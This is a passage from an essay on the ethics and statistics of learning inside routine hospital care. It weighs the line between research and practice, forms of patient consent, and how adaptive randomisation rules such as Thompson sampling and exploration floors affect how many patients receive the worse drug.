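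The hospital also has a reason to prefer whichever description brings less scrutiny. *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (Faden, Kass and colleagues, 2013) argues that the burden of research review tempts institutions to redesign projects to avoid having them classified as research, even at the expense of rigour. The hospital could drop the random draw, compare the patients who got each drug, and call the project quality improvement. It might then avoid the committee, but confounding by indication would return.

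### The case for relaxing the line

Faden and colleagues want to replace the Belmont line. According to The Hastings Center's *Experts Propose Overhaul of Ethics Oversight of Research* (2013), one of the people calling for the change was the main architect of the existing framework. They group trials, quality improvement and safety projects together as "learning activities". An activity belongs in the group if it involves delivering care or using individual health information, and aims to improve care or the way a health system provides it. The label no longer decides how much protection patients get. Seven obligations do:

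1. Respect the rights and dignity of patients.
2. Respect the judgement of clinicians.
3. Provide optimal care to each patient.
4. Avoid imposing nonclinical risks and burdens, such as lost privacy or extra visits.
5. Address unjust inequalities in health and care.
6. Carry out continuous learning that improves care. Clinicians, researchers, institutions, payers and purchasers bear this obligation.
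7. Contribute to the common purpose of improving care. Patients bear this one.

The paper does not rank the obligations, so people have to settle conflicts case by case. It does say that respect for a clinician's judgement matters less where she has little evidence to base it on. Its example is the choice of a first drug for high blood pressure, where for most patients little evidence supports preferring one drug to another. The same reasoning would let the hospital override its consultants' habits in choosing between A and B.

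For optimal care, they compare the net clinical benefit patients can expect with the benefit those patients would probably have had without the learning activity. Under the hospital's old habits, 450 of its 1,000 patients a year got B. If B's recovery rate is 4 percentage points lower for every kind of patient, about 18 patients a year failed to recover because they got B instead of A. Randomising with even odds would raise that number to 20. If A is worse by the same margin, the number is 22 under the old habits and 20 with randomisation. Nobody knows beforehand which drug is worse, so randomising leaves patients' prospects about the same.

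Once the hospital knows that A is better, it can give everyone A, so the old habits of doctors who did not know this are too lenient a standard. An exploration floor of 5% for B gains about 16 recoveries a year over those habits, but loses two compared with giving everyone A.

Another argument is that ordinary care is already, in effect, an uncontrolled experiment when two patients with the same infection get different drugs because different doctors were on duty. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* describes trials that compare treatments already in use as replacing arbitrary selection with random selection. A patient's chance of getting each drug may hardly change, but the trial lets researchers learn from the results.

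Giving a treatment widely before learning whether it works can harm many patients. About 40,000 American women with breast cancer had high-dose chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant outside the trial of that treatment, while only about 1,000 joined it. The trial showed that the treatment had no advantage over standard therapy and caused considerable harm.

This argument shows that leaving things alone is not automatically the safe choice, but it covers only treatments that doctors already give. Calling their habits an experiment also ignores Fried's point that a doctor who prescribes B out of habit at least believes it suits her patient. The breast cancer case suggests that ordinary care has too little oversight, which is a weak reason for giving research less. Faden and colleagues accept that patients are underprotected in ordinary care, but they do not think the answer is simply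 to extend research review to all of it. They would rather free reviewers from low-risk work. Relias Media's *Call to revamp ethical framework on human research* includes a similar complaint, that boards use so much of their limited resources on unproblematic projects that they have too little left for high-stakes ones.

Berry wants to revise the Belmont Report. He calls it outdated because ethicists and trialists of its time did not appreciate what Bayesian decision methods could do, and he wants it to recognise that a trial can both produce good science and treat its participants well. He thinks the proper goal of clinical research is to treat patients effectively, and that a patient in a trial counts as much as one who falls ill after it.

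Berry argues that a trial's design should therefore depend on how many people have the disease, now and in future. In the United States, coronary artery disease kills about 380,000 people a year, while Tay–Sachs disease, a fatal genetic disorder, affects fewer than 50 newborns a year. Randomising thousands of heart patients may be reasonable, because so many later patients will use the answer. For Tay–Sachs, Berry would give each new therapy to every available patient until the death rate showed that it was no improvement on standard care.

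The Tay–Sachs plan already looks a lot like care that keeps learning, but Berry is writing about trials, whose designers fix the rules for adapting before the first patient enrols. His argument is a reason for trials to treat their participants better, but it does not show that a hospital may do without a trial's safeguards. The commission had also accepted that treatment and research can go together, so he disagrees more with how trialists rank the two aims than with the rule that someone should review the work. He also has a professional interest in the matter through Berry Consultants, which designs adaptive trials.

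### Whether patients owe their participation

The duty that Faden and colleagues place on patients is the most disputable part of their framework, though they expected critics to find all of it premature and too sweeping. They argue that everyone has an interest in good care at a bearable cost, and that no health system can provide it efficiently unless nearly everyone contributes. They also appeal to reciprocity, arguing that today's patient benefits from what doctors learned by treating earlier patients and so owes something proportionate in return. In their view, fees and taxes do not meet this obligation, because money cannot replace information about her own care.

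The duty would probably require patients to let researchers use a registry or de-identified records, and to answer staff questions about their care. They would have no duty to join a randomised trial of an investigational device, and nobody could enrol them in one without their express consent. Randomising patients between two licensed drugs falls somewhere between these examples.

Reciprocity is a reasonable ground for some duty, but a weaker one for a patient whom the system has served badly. Faden and colleagues themselves cite evidence that American adults receive only about half of the therapies that guidelines recommend for them. They also make participation in the learning that is integrated with care a condition of being a patient in such a system, and this step from a duty to a requirement is a harder problem. Many people think they ought to donate blood, but very few would let a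 surgeon refuse to operate on those who don't. A patient can likewise owe a contribution without the hospital having a right to make treatment depend on it.

### The case for keeping it

Pragmatic trials test treatments under the conditions of everyday care. According to *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials*, it is unclear whether a system that did not separate research from practice would be preferable, or how it would satisfy existing regulations. In 2024, the consensus statement *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* still listed the distinction between research and practice as a dilemma.

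One reason for caution is that patients may find it hard to refuse. Someone who declines a trial can usually go on with ordinary care, but if ordinary care is the experiment, declining it may mean finding another hospital. A patient with a serious infection at three in the morning cannot do that. The Belmont commissioners worried that prison conditions might subtly push people into volunteering. Although a ward is not a prison, illness also narrows a patient's choices, and she depends on the people asking her to take part. *Stakeholder views regarding ethical issues in the design and conduct of pragmatic trials* raises a similar concern about clinical staff who recruit patients during routine visits.

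Patients never chose which doctor was on duty, as a defender of the learning hospital can point out, but that doctor can change the prescription when a patient objects. The hospital could address much of the worry about choice by letting any patient opt out of randomisation and still be treated. It could not do so if participation were a condition of care.

A separate problem is that ordinary care has no protocol. A trial's protocol records, before anyone has seen results, which outcome will count, how many patients the investigators need and what would make them stop. If a hospital's managers change the outcome in the second year because early results looked unpromising, or lower the exploration floor during a busy winter, no document shows that they departed from a plan. Without an end date, nobody has to decide whether the question is still worth asking.

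The hospital also has its own interest. Suppose insurers pay it a fixed sum for each admission, so every extra day a patient stays costs it money, and its managers tell the system to count discharge within five days as success.

| | Home within 5 days | Recovered at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 70% | 75% |
| Drug B | 60% | 80% |

The odds would shift towards A, although more patients recover on B. Nobody would have falsified anything, and the managers might sincerely think that early discharge is good for patients. Sim gives a statistical reason to expect the same problem even without a financial motive. The odds can respond only to results that arrive in time. These are usually short-term outcomes, which may not agree with the outcomes that matter more.

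Faden and colleagues say that institutions have a duty to learn because they have unique access to clinical information and control over care. That control is also a good reason for someone outside the hospital to approve the outcome the hospital measures. Drug companies also profit from trials, and this conflict of interest is managed partly by fixing the outcome in advance and showing interim results to an independent committee. A learning hospital could adopt both measures, and the objection applies to those that do not.

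### What each form of consent protects

If Freedman is right that consent cannot justify offering an inferior drug, the dispute over forms of consent concerns only treatments that doctors could properly offer anyway. *Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials* (Goldstein, Weijer and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 articles on such trials and found that the need for consent was one of four major themes.

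Full written consent gives patients the most protection. The patient learns that her drug will be chosen at random and that the hospital hopes to learn from the result, and she can take her time, ask questions and refuse. But it protects only people who understand what they are agreeing to, and Sim reports considerable evidence that understanding and recall are hard to achieve. It also affects who takes part, because patients who are feverish or read the form's language poorly may never sign, and the results then leave them out.

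The hospital could instead fold a short form of consent into the ordinary consultation. The doctor would explain that both drugs are standard, that nobody knows which is better, and that the computer will pick one unless either of them has a preference, then record the patient's answer. The patient would keep her veto and know about the draw, but would hear much less detail. Wouters and colleagues describe a similar trial, run through an existing patient registry, in which patients gave oral consent before randomisation. The weakness is that the doctor would have two potentially conflicting duties in a single conversation. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2023) describes this conflict between a clinician's duty to give personal care and an investigator's duty to follow the protocol.

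General notice takes even less effort. Faden and colleagues suggest telling patients about learning activities when they enrol, and through waiting-room posters, newsletters and websites. If the hospital adds a right to opt out, notice protects people who see it and object strongly. If 100 of the 1,000 patients would refuse when asked, and the notice reaches three in ten of them, about 30 opt out and the other 70 take part in something they would have refused. Unlike a signed form, notice also lets journalists, patient groups and the hospital's own staff read about the activities and complain.

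If the hospital neither informs patients nor asks for their consent, it gets complete data, but patients rely on a committee to protect them. The committee can look after their welfare but cannot know what each of them would have wanted. The best argument for going without consent comes from Faden and colleagues' account of autonomy. They think respecting autonomy mainly means letting people shape the basic course of their lives, and that many health care decisions, such as how often to repeat a simple laboratory test, do not affect anything the patient values deeply. They would still seek consent whenever a learning activity might worsen care or add burdens.

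The choice between A and B may well be of this kind if both are infusions with the same side effects, but not if one of them can damage hearing, especially when the patient is a musician. Some patients would also mind being assigned a drug at random, however similar the drugs, and the hospital cannot tell who they are without asking.

In another design, researchers randomise patients first and then seek consent only from those assigned to the new treatment. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* explains that patients in the control group continue with their usual care and are told nothing specific about the trial, although researchers use their records. Control patients therefore get the care they would have had anyway. This does not hold for the hospital, where both drugs are usual care and randomisation may still change which one a patient gets.

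*Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials*, a survey of pragmatic trials published from 2014 to 2019, found that going without consent was becoming more common and that few trials reported using the alternatives designed for them. It suggests that investigators and committees may be treating a full written form and a waiver as the only choices. Getting short spoken consent from 1,000 patients, at three minutes each, would take the hospital's doctors about 50 hours a year. That is so little time that going without consent is hard to defend in this case. It would be easier to defend for a change that affects a whole ward at once, such as a new cleaning routine, because one patient cannot opt out of that.

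### Telling patients about moving odds

Consent becomes harder when a patient's odds of getting each treatment change during the study. Sim says she would have to understand that the odds change as results come in, but that she may still get the drug that is doing worse so far. She would also have to understand that the trend may reverse, and that the odds are based on almost no data for the first patients and on more for later ones. He adds that this information goes out of date, so researchers should keep revising what they tell new patients and should also update those already taking part.

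Thompson's rule gives the forty-first patient at the hospital about an 85% chance of being assigned A. If the doctor tells her this, she may sensibly ask for A. If most patients do the same, hardly anyone is left to randomise and the system stops learning about B. If the doctor does not tell her, he withholds something she would probably want to know. The Belmont Report counts it as a lack of respect to withhold, without compelling reasons, information that a person needs for a considered judgement.

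In a trial with fixed odds, patients also don't see the interim results, but investigators can tell them their odds truthfully because 50:50 odds reveal nothing about those results. When the odds change with the results, anyone who learns the odds learns roughly what the results are. Sim notes that patients who discover they are on the trailing drug may drop out, and that regular updates would probably make it impossible to keep patients and investigators unaware of which treatment is doing better.

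The hospital could describe the rule to patients without giving the current figures. The doctor would say that the computer is more likely to assign whichever drug has done better so far, that the lead may be due to luck, and that the patient may get either drug. This is honest and people can understand it, but it still withholds the figures. Investigators publish a trial's figures when it ends, but this system never ends, so the hospital would need to set dates for publishing what it has found.

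### Whether adaptive odds correct the therapeutic misconception

Researchers first described the therapeutic misconception about forty years ago, while studying how well participants understood a randomised trial of a psychiatric drug. Participants could describe randomisation in theory. But Heynemann and colleagues report that one man, when asked how he would get his own treatment, answered "I hope it isn't by chance", and expected that each participant would probably receive the medication they needed.

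Meurer, Lewis and Berry, as quoted by Sim, argue that designs with adaptive odds may "close the gap between what trial participants believe and what they experience", because patients who join later have a better chance of getting the treatment that turns out to be superior. On this view the patient's belief is still inaccurate, but the trial comes closer to matching it.

Sim thinks adaptive odds make the misconception worse. Shifting the odds for everybody does not fit treatment to any one patient's needs, but a patient who hears that the odds depend on the results may easily conclude that they depend on her own case. A more complicated explanation may also obscure the fact that chance is still involved. Sim describes a related error, therapeutic misestimation, in which a patient expects too much benefit or too little harm. For example, someone assigned to the leading drug may take its provisional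 lead as proof that it is better.

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing two beliefs that a patient may hold. If she joins when the odds are 80:20 in favour of the drug that is doing better, she may believe that she will probably get that drug. This is true, though it would be false at even odds. She may also believe that the drug was picked for her, which is false in both cases. Meurer, Lewis and Berry have a point about her prospects, but Sim's point is about her understanding, which consent depends on, so Sim has the stronger argument about consent. Her prospects are also less certain than they sound, because chance results can temporarily tilt the odds towards the worse drug.

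Some designs narrow the gap between the two beliefs. Heynemann and colleagues describe BATTLE, a lung cancer trial in which investigators sorted patients into five groups by biomarker and adjusted the odds of receiving each treatment according to how it had done in patients with a similar profile. Those patients could correctly think that something about their own tumour had influenced their assignment. The hospital's system could do the same with kidney function and age. There would still be a random draw, but a patient who knows that the computer has read her record may find that very hard to believe. Heynemann and colleagues conclude that newer designs and closer integration with care make the misconception more likely, but also less clearly a mistake, because participants may now have more to gain. They also report that nobody had yet examined how participants understand adaptive randomisation.

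The people in that first study had at least heard that they were in a trial. But if a hospital randomises patients in ordinary care without telling them, a patient who understands everything she is told will still assume that her doctor chose the drug, because doctors normally do.

### A trial and a learning service, point by point

| | Trial with an end date | Ordinary care that keeps learning |
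|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To answer a stated question, mainly for later patients | To treat this patient and improve later decisions, in a balance that depends on the software's settings |
| Duration | Until a planned date or number of patients | Until somebody switches it off |
| Choice | Patients can usually refuse and receive ordinary care | Refusing may mean going elsewhere, unless the hospital offers a way out of the draw |
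| Monitoring | A committee independent of the investigators can see interim results | The hospital watches itself, unless it appoints outsiders |
| Stopping | The investigators agree on rules beforehand | The software can lower a drug's odds, but someone has to decide when to withdraw it or end the draw |
| Who benefits | Later patients, and participants to some extent if the odds shift the right way | Later patients, sometimes the same patient on her next admission, and the hospital |

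Nothing in the right-hand column makes it more acceptable to give a patient a drug that every informed expert has abandoned. The drug would do the patient as much harm on an ordinary ward as in a study, so the limit on which treatments may be randomised should be the same in both settings.

The row on benefit is the most favourable to learning in care. A patient with asthma or diabetes may return for decades and gain from what the hospital learned by treating her the first time, so the reciprocity Faden and colleagues describe is real for her. A patient with a single acute infection will probably never benefit from what the hospital learns by treating him, and is closer to a trial participant who helps strangers.

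Most of the other differences are organisational, and the hospital could remove them. It could appoint an outside committee, write down the outcome and the conditions for dropping a drug, and let patients opt out of the draw while staying at the hospital. It could also seek approval for one year at a time, publish its results at the end of each year, and stop the draw unless the committee agrees that the question is still open. The indefinite experiment would then become a series of one-year trials. This would require some paperwork and might slow the hospital's response when resistance to one of the drugs begins to spread.

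## How many patients exploration exposes to the worse treatment

Splitting an indefinite experiment into one-year trials limits how long the hospital can keep giving patients the worse drug. The number of patients who get it during a trial depends on the rule that sets each patient's chance of receiving each drug. Statisticians have studied many such rules, some by proof and some by simulating thousands of trials, and the number varies widely from rule to rule.

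### Thompson's rule

Thompson's rule of 1933, now usually called Thompson sampling, can be written as a formula:

$$P(\text{next patient gets B}) = P(p_B > p_A \mid \text{results so far})$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the true, unknown recovery rates. The calculation starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each possible rate is before any results come in, and updates it with each new result. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the expected recovery rate after $s$ recoveries among $n$ patients is $(s+1)/(n+2)$.

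After 16 of 20 patients recover on A and 13 of 20 on B, the hospital's expected recovery rates are 17/22 (77%) for A and 14/22 (64%) for B. Both rates are still uncertain, so the rule gives the next patient about a 15% chance of B. A computer can apply the rule without calculating that chance, by drawing a recovery rate for each drug at random from the updated distributions and assigning the drug with the higher draw. If the results continued in the same proportions until each drug had 100 patients, the chance of assigning B would fall to about 1%.

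Thompson's odds react strongly to small numbers of results. In 2007 Peter Thall and Kyle Wathen proposed a milder version. If $q$ is the probability that B is better, B's chance of being assigned becomes

$$\frac{q^k}{q^k + (1-q)^k}$$

Setting $k$ to 1 gives Thompson's rule, and 0 gives a coin flip. With $k = 1/2$, the forty-first patient has about a 30% chance of getting B, instead of 15% under Thompson's rule. Thall and Wathen also suggested raising $k$ gradually from near 0 to 1/2 during the trial, so that the first few results barely change the odds.

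### Four patients

Berry works out which policy gives the highest expected number of recoveries in a trial of four patients. Both drugs start with a uniform prior, and each result arrives before the next patient needs treatment.

The first patient has a 1/2 chance of recovery on either drug. Suppose she gets A. If she recovers, A's expected recovery rate rises to 2/3 and the second patient gets A too. If she does not, A's expected rate falls to 1/3 and the second patient gets B, whose expected rate is still 1/2. The second patient's chance of recovery is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 7/12. The third patient may face any of four situations.

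| First two results | Probability | Third patient gets | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery on A, recovery on A | 1/3 | A | 3/4 |
| Recovery on A, failure on A | 1/6 | B | 1/2 |
| Failure on A, recovery on B | 1/4 | B | 2/3 |
| Failure on A, failure on B | 1/4 | Either | 1/3 |

In the second row, A has had one success and one failure, so its expected rate is back at 1/2, the same as B's. The third patient therefore has the same chance of recovery on either drug, but nobody has tried B yet, so a result on B is more useful for choosing the fourth patient's drug. The fourth patient's chance of recovery is 7/12 if the third takes B and 11/20 if the third takes A.

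Berry gives the four patients' chances as 1/2, 7/12, 5/9 and 7/12, which average 5/9. Any plan that ignores the results, including a coin flip for everyone, averages 1/2. His last two figures seem to be mistakes. Multiplying out the rows of the table gives the third patient 7/12, and following the same policy one step further gives the fourth 11/18. This raises the average to 41/72, or about 57% instead of 56%. Berry uses the dip at the third patient to illustrate that the chances need not rise with every patient, but the recalculated figures have no dip. His main point still holds, since even four patients have a better average chance when each treatment depends on earlier results.

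With 100 patients, Berry reports an average recovery rate of 64.9%. As the number of patients grows, this average approaches 2/3, the average rate if the better drug were known from the start. Finding the best policy means working backwards from the last patient through every possible set of results, and the computer storage needed grows with the cube of the number of patients.

### How many patients stand to gain

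The third patient in Berry's example loses nothing by exploring, but exploration usually lowers some patient's expected chance of recovery. Suppose doctors know from long experience that A cures 60% of patients, while B is new and its cure rate has a uniform prior, so its expected rate is 50%. A patient given B instead of A has an expected chance of recovery 10 percentage points lower. If she recovers, B's expected rate rises to 67%, about 7 points higher than A's, and later patients can benefit by taking B. If she doesn't, later patients get A.

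Those two outcomes are equally likely, so each later patient gains 1/30 of a recovery on average. The single test loses 1/10 of a recovery, so it increases expected recoveries overall if more than three patients follow. If 300 follow, they gain ten recoveries on average.

The patient horizon is the total number of people who will benefit from an answer, in the trial and after it. Anscombe and Colton introduced the idea independently in 1963. In Berry's version, the last "patient" in the calculation stands for everyone treated after the trial, all of whom get the drug that did better.

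The horizon also affects how large an ordinary trial with even odds should be. Suppose the true recovery rates are 80% and 75%, and that after the trial everyone gets whichever drug had more recoveries. A larger trial gives the worse drug to more participants but is less likely to pick the wrong drug for everyone else. The trial sizes below minimise the total number of people given the worse drug.

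| Patient horizon | Best trial size | Expected number given the worse drug, in the trial and after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 270 | about 250 (25%) |
| 10,000 | about 1,100 | about 760 (8%) |
| 100,000 | about 2,200 | about 1,340 (1.3%) |

A trial of 270 patients would be a poor choice for the largest group. The worse drug would do better in the trial about 16% of the time, so on average about 16,000 of the 100,000 patients would get it.

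In practice, nobody knows exactly how long the horizon is or how much the treatments differ. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, a review by David Robertson and three Cambridge colleagues, points out that the horizon can be short for reasons other than a disease's rarity, as in an epidemic that may end before many people can use the result. The review adds that trial designers almost never take prevalence into account.

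### A share that never reaches zero

Berry's calculation needs a last patient, or at least an estimate of how many there will be. Kundu, Dey and Biswas (2026), in *Randomized Adaptive Sequential Allocation and the Limits of Bounded Exposure*, prove what happens under some common rules as the number of patients grows without limit. They consider outcomes measured as a number, such as pain relief, and rules that turn the difference between the two treatments' averages into odds by a fixed smooth formula. In the probit version, the chance of getting the worse treatment approaches

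$$\Phi(-\Delta/c)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\Delta$ is the true difference between the treatments, and $c$ is a number the designer picks. A larger $c$ keeps the odds closer to even.

If patients' outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and the treatments differ by 0.5, about 31% of patients get the worse treatment in the long run with $c = 1$, and about 2.3% with $c = 0.25$. Among 10,000 patients, that is roughly 3,100 and 230 people respectively. The designer can make the share very small but not zero, so the number of people who get the worse treatment grows in proportion to the number treated.

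To prove this, suppose the rule stopped assigning a treatment for good. That treatment's average would then stop changing, but its chance of being assigned would stay above some positive number, so with endless patients the draw would eventually pick it again. Both treatments therefore keep getting patients forever, and their averages converge to their true values. The assignment odds then converge to a level that depends only on the true difference and $c$, and the share of patients on each treatment converges to match those odds.

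The average share of patients given the worse treatment converges fairly quickly to its theoretical limit, which is 18.4% for a difference of 0.9 and $c = 1$. In 10,000 simulated trials with those values, the share averaged 24% when the trial had 25 patients and 17.5% when it had 400. Individual trials varied a good deal around those averages, especially the small ones.

This result does not apply to Thompson's rule, although that rule also changes the odds smoothly. Its odds depend on the size of the difference between the treatments relative to the uncertainty in that difference, which shrinks as results come in. Kundu and colleagues make this point about any rule that divides the difference by its standard error. Under Thompson's rule, the share of patients who get the worse treatment approaches zero, and their number grows only with the logarithm of the number treated.

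### Rules that stop giving the worse treatment

The simplest way to stop exploring is to give every patient the treatment with the higher average so far. Kundu and others proved in an earlier paper that under this rule, one of the two treatments goes to only a limited number of patients, however long the trial lasts. The drawback they emphasise is that doctors can predict the assignments and so influence who gets which treatment.

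A worse drawback is that the guarantee covers whichever treatment ends up with fewer patients, which may be the better one. Because the rule only exploits, it can keep favouring the worse treatment after an unlucky start.

A cooling rule is meant to avoid both problems. It starts with odds close to even and shrinks $c$ as results accumulate, so the draw becomes almost certain to pick the leading treatment. Whether the number of patients on the worse treatment stays finite depends on how fast $c$ shrinks. If $c$ falls as $\gamma/\sqrt{\log n}$ and the true difference is 0.5, the number stays finite for $\gamma$ below about 0.35 and grows without limit at or above that value. Choosing $\gamma$ well therefore requires knowing the difference the trial is meant to measure. These results also assume that the two averages are already in the correct order and stay that way. If $c$ shrinks too fast,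 the rule can get stuck on the worse treatment, as the simpler rule can.

Kundu and colleagues solve this by assigning some patients by coin flip, and doing so less often over time. If patient number $n$ has a $1/\sqrt{n}$ chance of being assigned by coin flip, the worse treatment goes to roughly 100 of the first 10,000 patients and 1,000 of the first million. The share of patients who get the worse treatment falls towards zero, and the rule settles on the better treatment with probability one.

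Sparing patients in this way leaves less information about the treatment they avoided. If only 100 of 10,000 patients receive the worse treatment, the uncertainty in its average outcome is about ten times as large as for the better one. If the number of patients who receive it stays finite, however many are treated in total, the estimate of its average never becomes reliable. This may not matter much to a hospital that only wants to prescribe the better drug, but it matters to anyone who needs to know how much better the drug is, perhaps because it costs more or has unpleasant side effects.

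### What a permanent floor costs

Suppose a health service treats 10,000 patients a year for a serious infection, and 30% die on drug A and 35% on drug B. The software has already estimated these rates accurately, but its exploration floor still assigns 10% of patients to B. So 1,000 patients a year get B, and about 50 more of them die than would have died on A.

The number of extra deaths each year is the floor times the number of patients times the difference in death rates, here 0.10 × 10,000 × 0.05 = 50. More data does not reduce it, so the total over ten years is 500. A single trial with even odds and 2,000 patients would also give B to about 1,000 people, but it would cause only about 50 extra deaths in total. Under the $1/\sqrt{n}$ scheme, where coin flips become rarer, the flips would give B to about 316 of the 100,000 patients treated over ten years and cause about 16 extra deaths,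 plus those that occurred while it was still unclear which drug was better.

Designers should also say exactly what a 10% floor means. It could mean that 10% of patients get B, or that the software flips a coin for 10% of patients. With the coin flip, only 5% get B, and exploration causes 25 extra deaths a year. Under London's rule, no floor is acceptable, however small, once B is inadmissible.

### What a floor can detect

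The proofs about cooling rules assume that the treatments' true averages never change, which is a poor assumption for antibiotics. Suppose that after ten years, resistant bacteria raise the death rate on A to 40% while B's stays at 35%. If the health service keeps giving everyone A, about 500 more people die each year than would have died on B.

With the 10% floor, about 1,000 patients a year take B for comparison. After one year, the 5-point difference would be about three times its standard error, so the service would very probably detect it. With the $1/\sqrt{n}$ scheme, coin flips would by then send only about 16 patients a year to B, far too few to detect the difference. On these figures, the floor makes up for the harm it does to patients if once every ten years it brings forward by a year a change that the service would otherwise have missed.

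This argument is serious, but it overstates the case for the floor. If the death rate among thousands of patients on A rose from 30% to 40%, the service would notice within weeks without giving anyone B, and could then start a new trial. A floor is most useful for detecting changes that show up only on B, such as a better dose, found by doctors elsewhere, that cuts its death rate to 25%. Even then, the service could instead run a new trial of 2,000 patients every five years. If nothing had changed, each trial would cause about 50 extra deaths, compared with 250 over five years of the floor, but the service might learn of an improvement several years late.

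A floor also helps only if the software gives recent results more weight than old ones. If the death rate on A is 30% for ten years and then 40% for one year, the average over all eleven years is still only 31%. Software that used that average would take another nine years to rate the drugs equal.

### When patients change during a trial

When patients' prospects change over time, shifting odds can also make one of two equally good drugs look better. Suppose that 60% of the first 500 patients recover on either drug, and that 80% of the next 500 do because they are less ill. Drug A has a lucky start, so the odds move from even to 80:20 in its favour, and a larger share of its patients then come from the less ill group.

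| | Recovered on A | Recovered on B |
|---|---|---|
| First 500 patients | 150 of 250 | 150 of 250 |
| Next 500 patients | 320 of 400 | 80 of 100 |
| All patients | 470 of 650 (72%) | 230 of 350 (66%) |

Drug A ends up more than 6 points ahead only because more of the healthier patients received it. With fixed odds of assignment, both drugs would have had the same mix of early and late patients.

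Robertson and colleagues describe simulations that measured how often this produces a false positive, a statistically significant difference between equally good treatments. Researchers normally accept a 5% risk of one. In simulated trials of 100 patients, Thall and Wathen's rule had a false positive rate of about 9% when patients' chance of success stayed constant and almost 15% when it rose by 24 percentage points during the trial, the steepest trend tested. For the forward-looking Gittins index, a rule from bandit theory that accounts for the value of learning for later patients, the rate rose from 5% to almost 25%. For a rule that kept the groups closer in size, it stayed just above 5% throughout.

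Analysts can correct the table above by comparing patients within each period. They can also model the trend, or rerun the random assignments on a computer many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. According to the review, these methods generally reduce statistical power. Keeping the odds away from extremes also helps. The simulations suggest that a trend does serious damage only if it changes the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points. This is more reassuring for a short trial than for a system that may run for a decade.

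Shifting the odds can also distort the measured recovery rates. If a drug's first patients do unusually badly, few others get it, so its measured rate stays too low, whereas a rate that starts too high comes back down as many more patients get the drug. Both drugs' measured rates are therefore too low on average, although the bias shrinks as more patients take each drug.

### How often the odds shift the wrong way

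On average, most adaptive rules give the better treatment to more than half of the patients, but in a single trial many more patients can still get the worse one. Thall, Fox and Wathen (2015), in *Statistical controversies in clinical research*, simulated trials with at most 200 patients and found that under Thompson's rule, the chance that the worse treatment went to over 20 more patients than the better one could be as high as 43%.

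Robertson and colleagues point out that this figure applies to one rule under one set of conditions, and that assigning patients by coin flip can also produce unequal groups. They simulated a range of rules 10,000 times each, with treatment success rates of 25% and 35% and no early stopping. These are some of the results for 200 patients.

| Rule | Average number on the worse treatment | Chance that it gets over 20 more patients than the better one | Average successes |
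|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 100 | 7% | 60 |
| Thompson | 53 | 14% | 65 |
| Thall and Wathen, $k = 1/2$ | 63 | 9% | 64 |
| Forward-looking Gittins index | 43 | 11% | 66 |
| Randomised play-the-winner | 93 | 1% | 61 |
| Doubly adaptive biased coin | 92 | under 1% | 61 |

Randomised play-the-winner assigns each patient a treatment by drawing a ball from an urn, and changes the mix of balls after each result. The doubly adaptive biased coin has a target ratio between the treatment groups, and adjusts the odds of assignment whenever the actual ratio differs from it.

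The rules that help most on average are also the riskiest. Compared with a coin flip, Thompson's rule almost halves the number of patients on the worse treatment and yields five of a possible ten extra successes. But in about one trial in forty, it gave the worse treatment to at least 191 of the 200 patients. The last two rules in the table almost never go badly wrong, but they spare only seven or eight patients the worse treatment.

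Larger trials reduce the risk but don't remove it. With 654 patients, Thompson's rule gave the worse treatment to about 97 on average, and its chance of favouring that treatment by more than 10% of the sample fell to 4%. In about one trial in forty, the version of the Gittins rule in the table still gave the worse treatment to about 636 patients or more. A larger difference between the treatments also reduces the risk. With 200 patients and success rates of 25% and 45%, Thompson's rule was less likely than assigning patients by coin flip to produce a large imbalance towards the worse treatment.

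A wrong shift is most likely when the treatments are nearly equally effective, which is also when it does the least harm. If their success rates differ by 1 percentage point, giving the worse treatment to 191 patients instead of 100 means less than one fewer success on average, compared with about nine fewer if they differ by 10 points. Thall's 43% is a good reason to ask for the full range of results before approving a rule, but it does not by itself measure how many patients the rule would harm.

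Most of this literature assumes that each result is known before the next patient arrives. At the hospital, where results take thirty days, about 80 patients would enter before the first result was known. By then, much of the possible benefit in a trial of 200 would be lost.

### Statistical power, and the dispute about it

A trial that gives fewer of its patients the worse treatment may also be less likely to identify the better one. Hey and Kimmelman (2015), in *Are Outcome-Adaptive Allocation Trials Ethical?*, call 1:1 allocation the most efficient scheme. If they are right, a trial that shifts allocation toward the treatment that seems to be doing better needs more patients to reach the same power, so it can give the worse treatment to more people even if they are a smaller share of the trial.

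For outcomes such as recovery, the most powerful ratio gives each treatment a share of patients proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is its recovery rate, rather than exactly equal shares. Outcomes vary more when the rate is near 50%, so a treatment with such a rate needs more patients. With the hospital's rates of 80% and 75%, this ratio would put 52% of patients on the worse drug, which few people would want. Shares proportional to $\sqrt{p}$ are a compromise that minimises the expected number of failures at a given power. Here they would put 51% of patients on the better drug, which is hardly different from an even split.

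The best-known criticism of shifting the odds is by Korn and Freidlin (2011), who simulated trials comparing a new treatment with a standard one and concluded that adapting the odds benefited participants modestly or not at all. In a reply, *A historical note*, Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) object that Korn and Freidlin tested only Thall and Wathen's rule. They compared designs by the number of patients each needs for 80% power. The table shows their results for success rates of 20% and 35%. Its last column extends these results to the first 240 patients with the disease, assuming that everyone treated after the trial gets the better treatment.

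| Design | Patients needed | On the worse treatment | Failures in the trial | Failures among 240 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 219 | 110 | 159 | 173 |
| 2:1 for the better treatment | 240 | 80 | 168 | 168 |
| Thall and Wathen | 218 | 69 | 152 | 166 |
| Hu and Zhang | 210 | 90 | 150 | 170 |

Zhu and colleagues favour the last design, a form of the doubly adaptive biased coin, because it needs the fewest patients and has the fewest failures in the trial. But part of its advantage comes from enrolling fewer people. It enrols nine fewer than the 1:1 design, and those nine still have the disease, so treatment will fail for some of them outside the trial. When the designs are compared over the same 240 people, Thall and Wathen's rule ranks first, and the 2:1 design moves from worst to second best.

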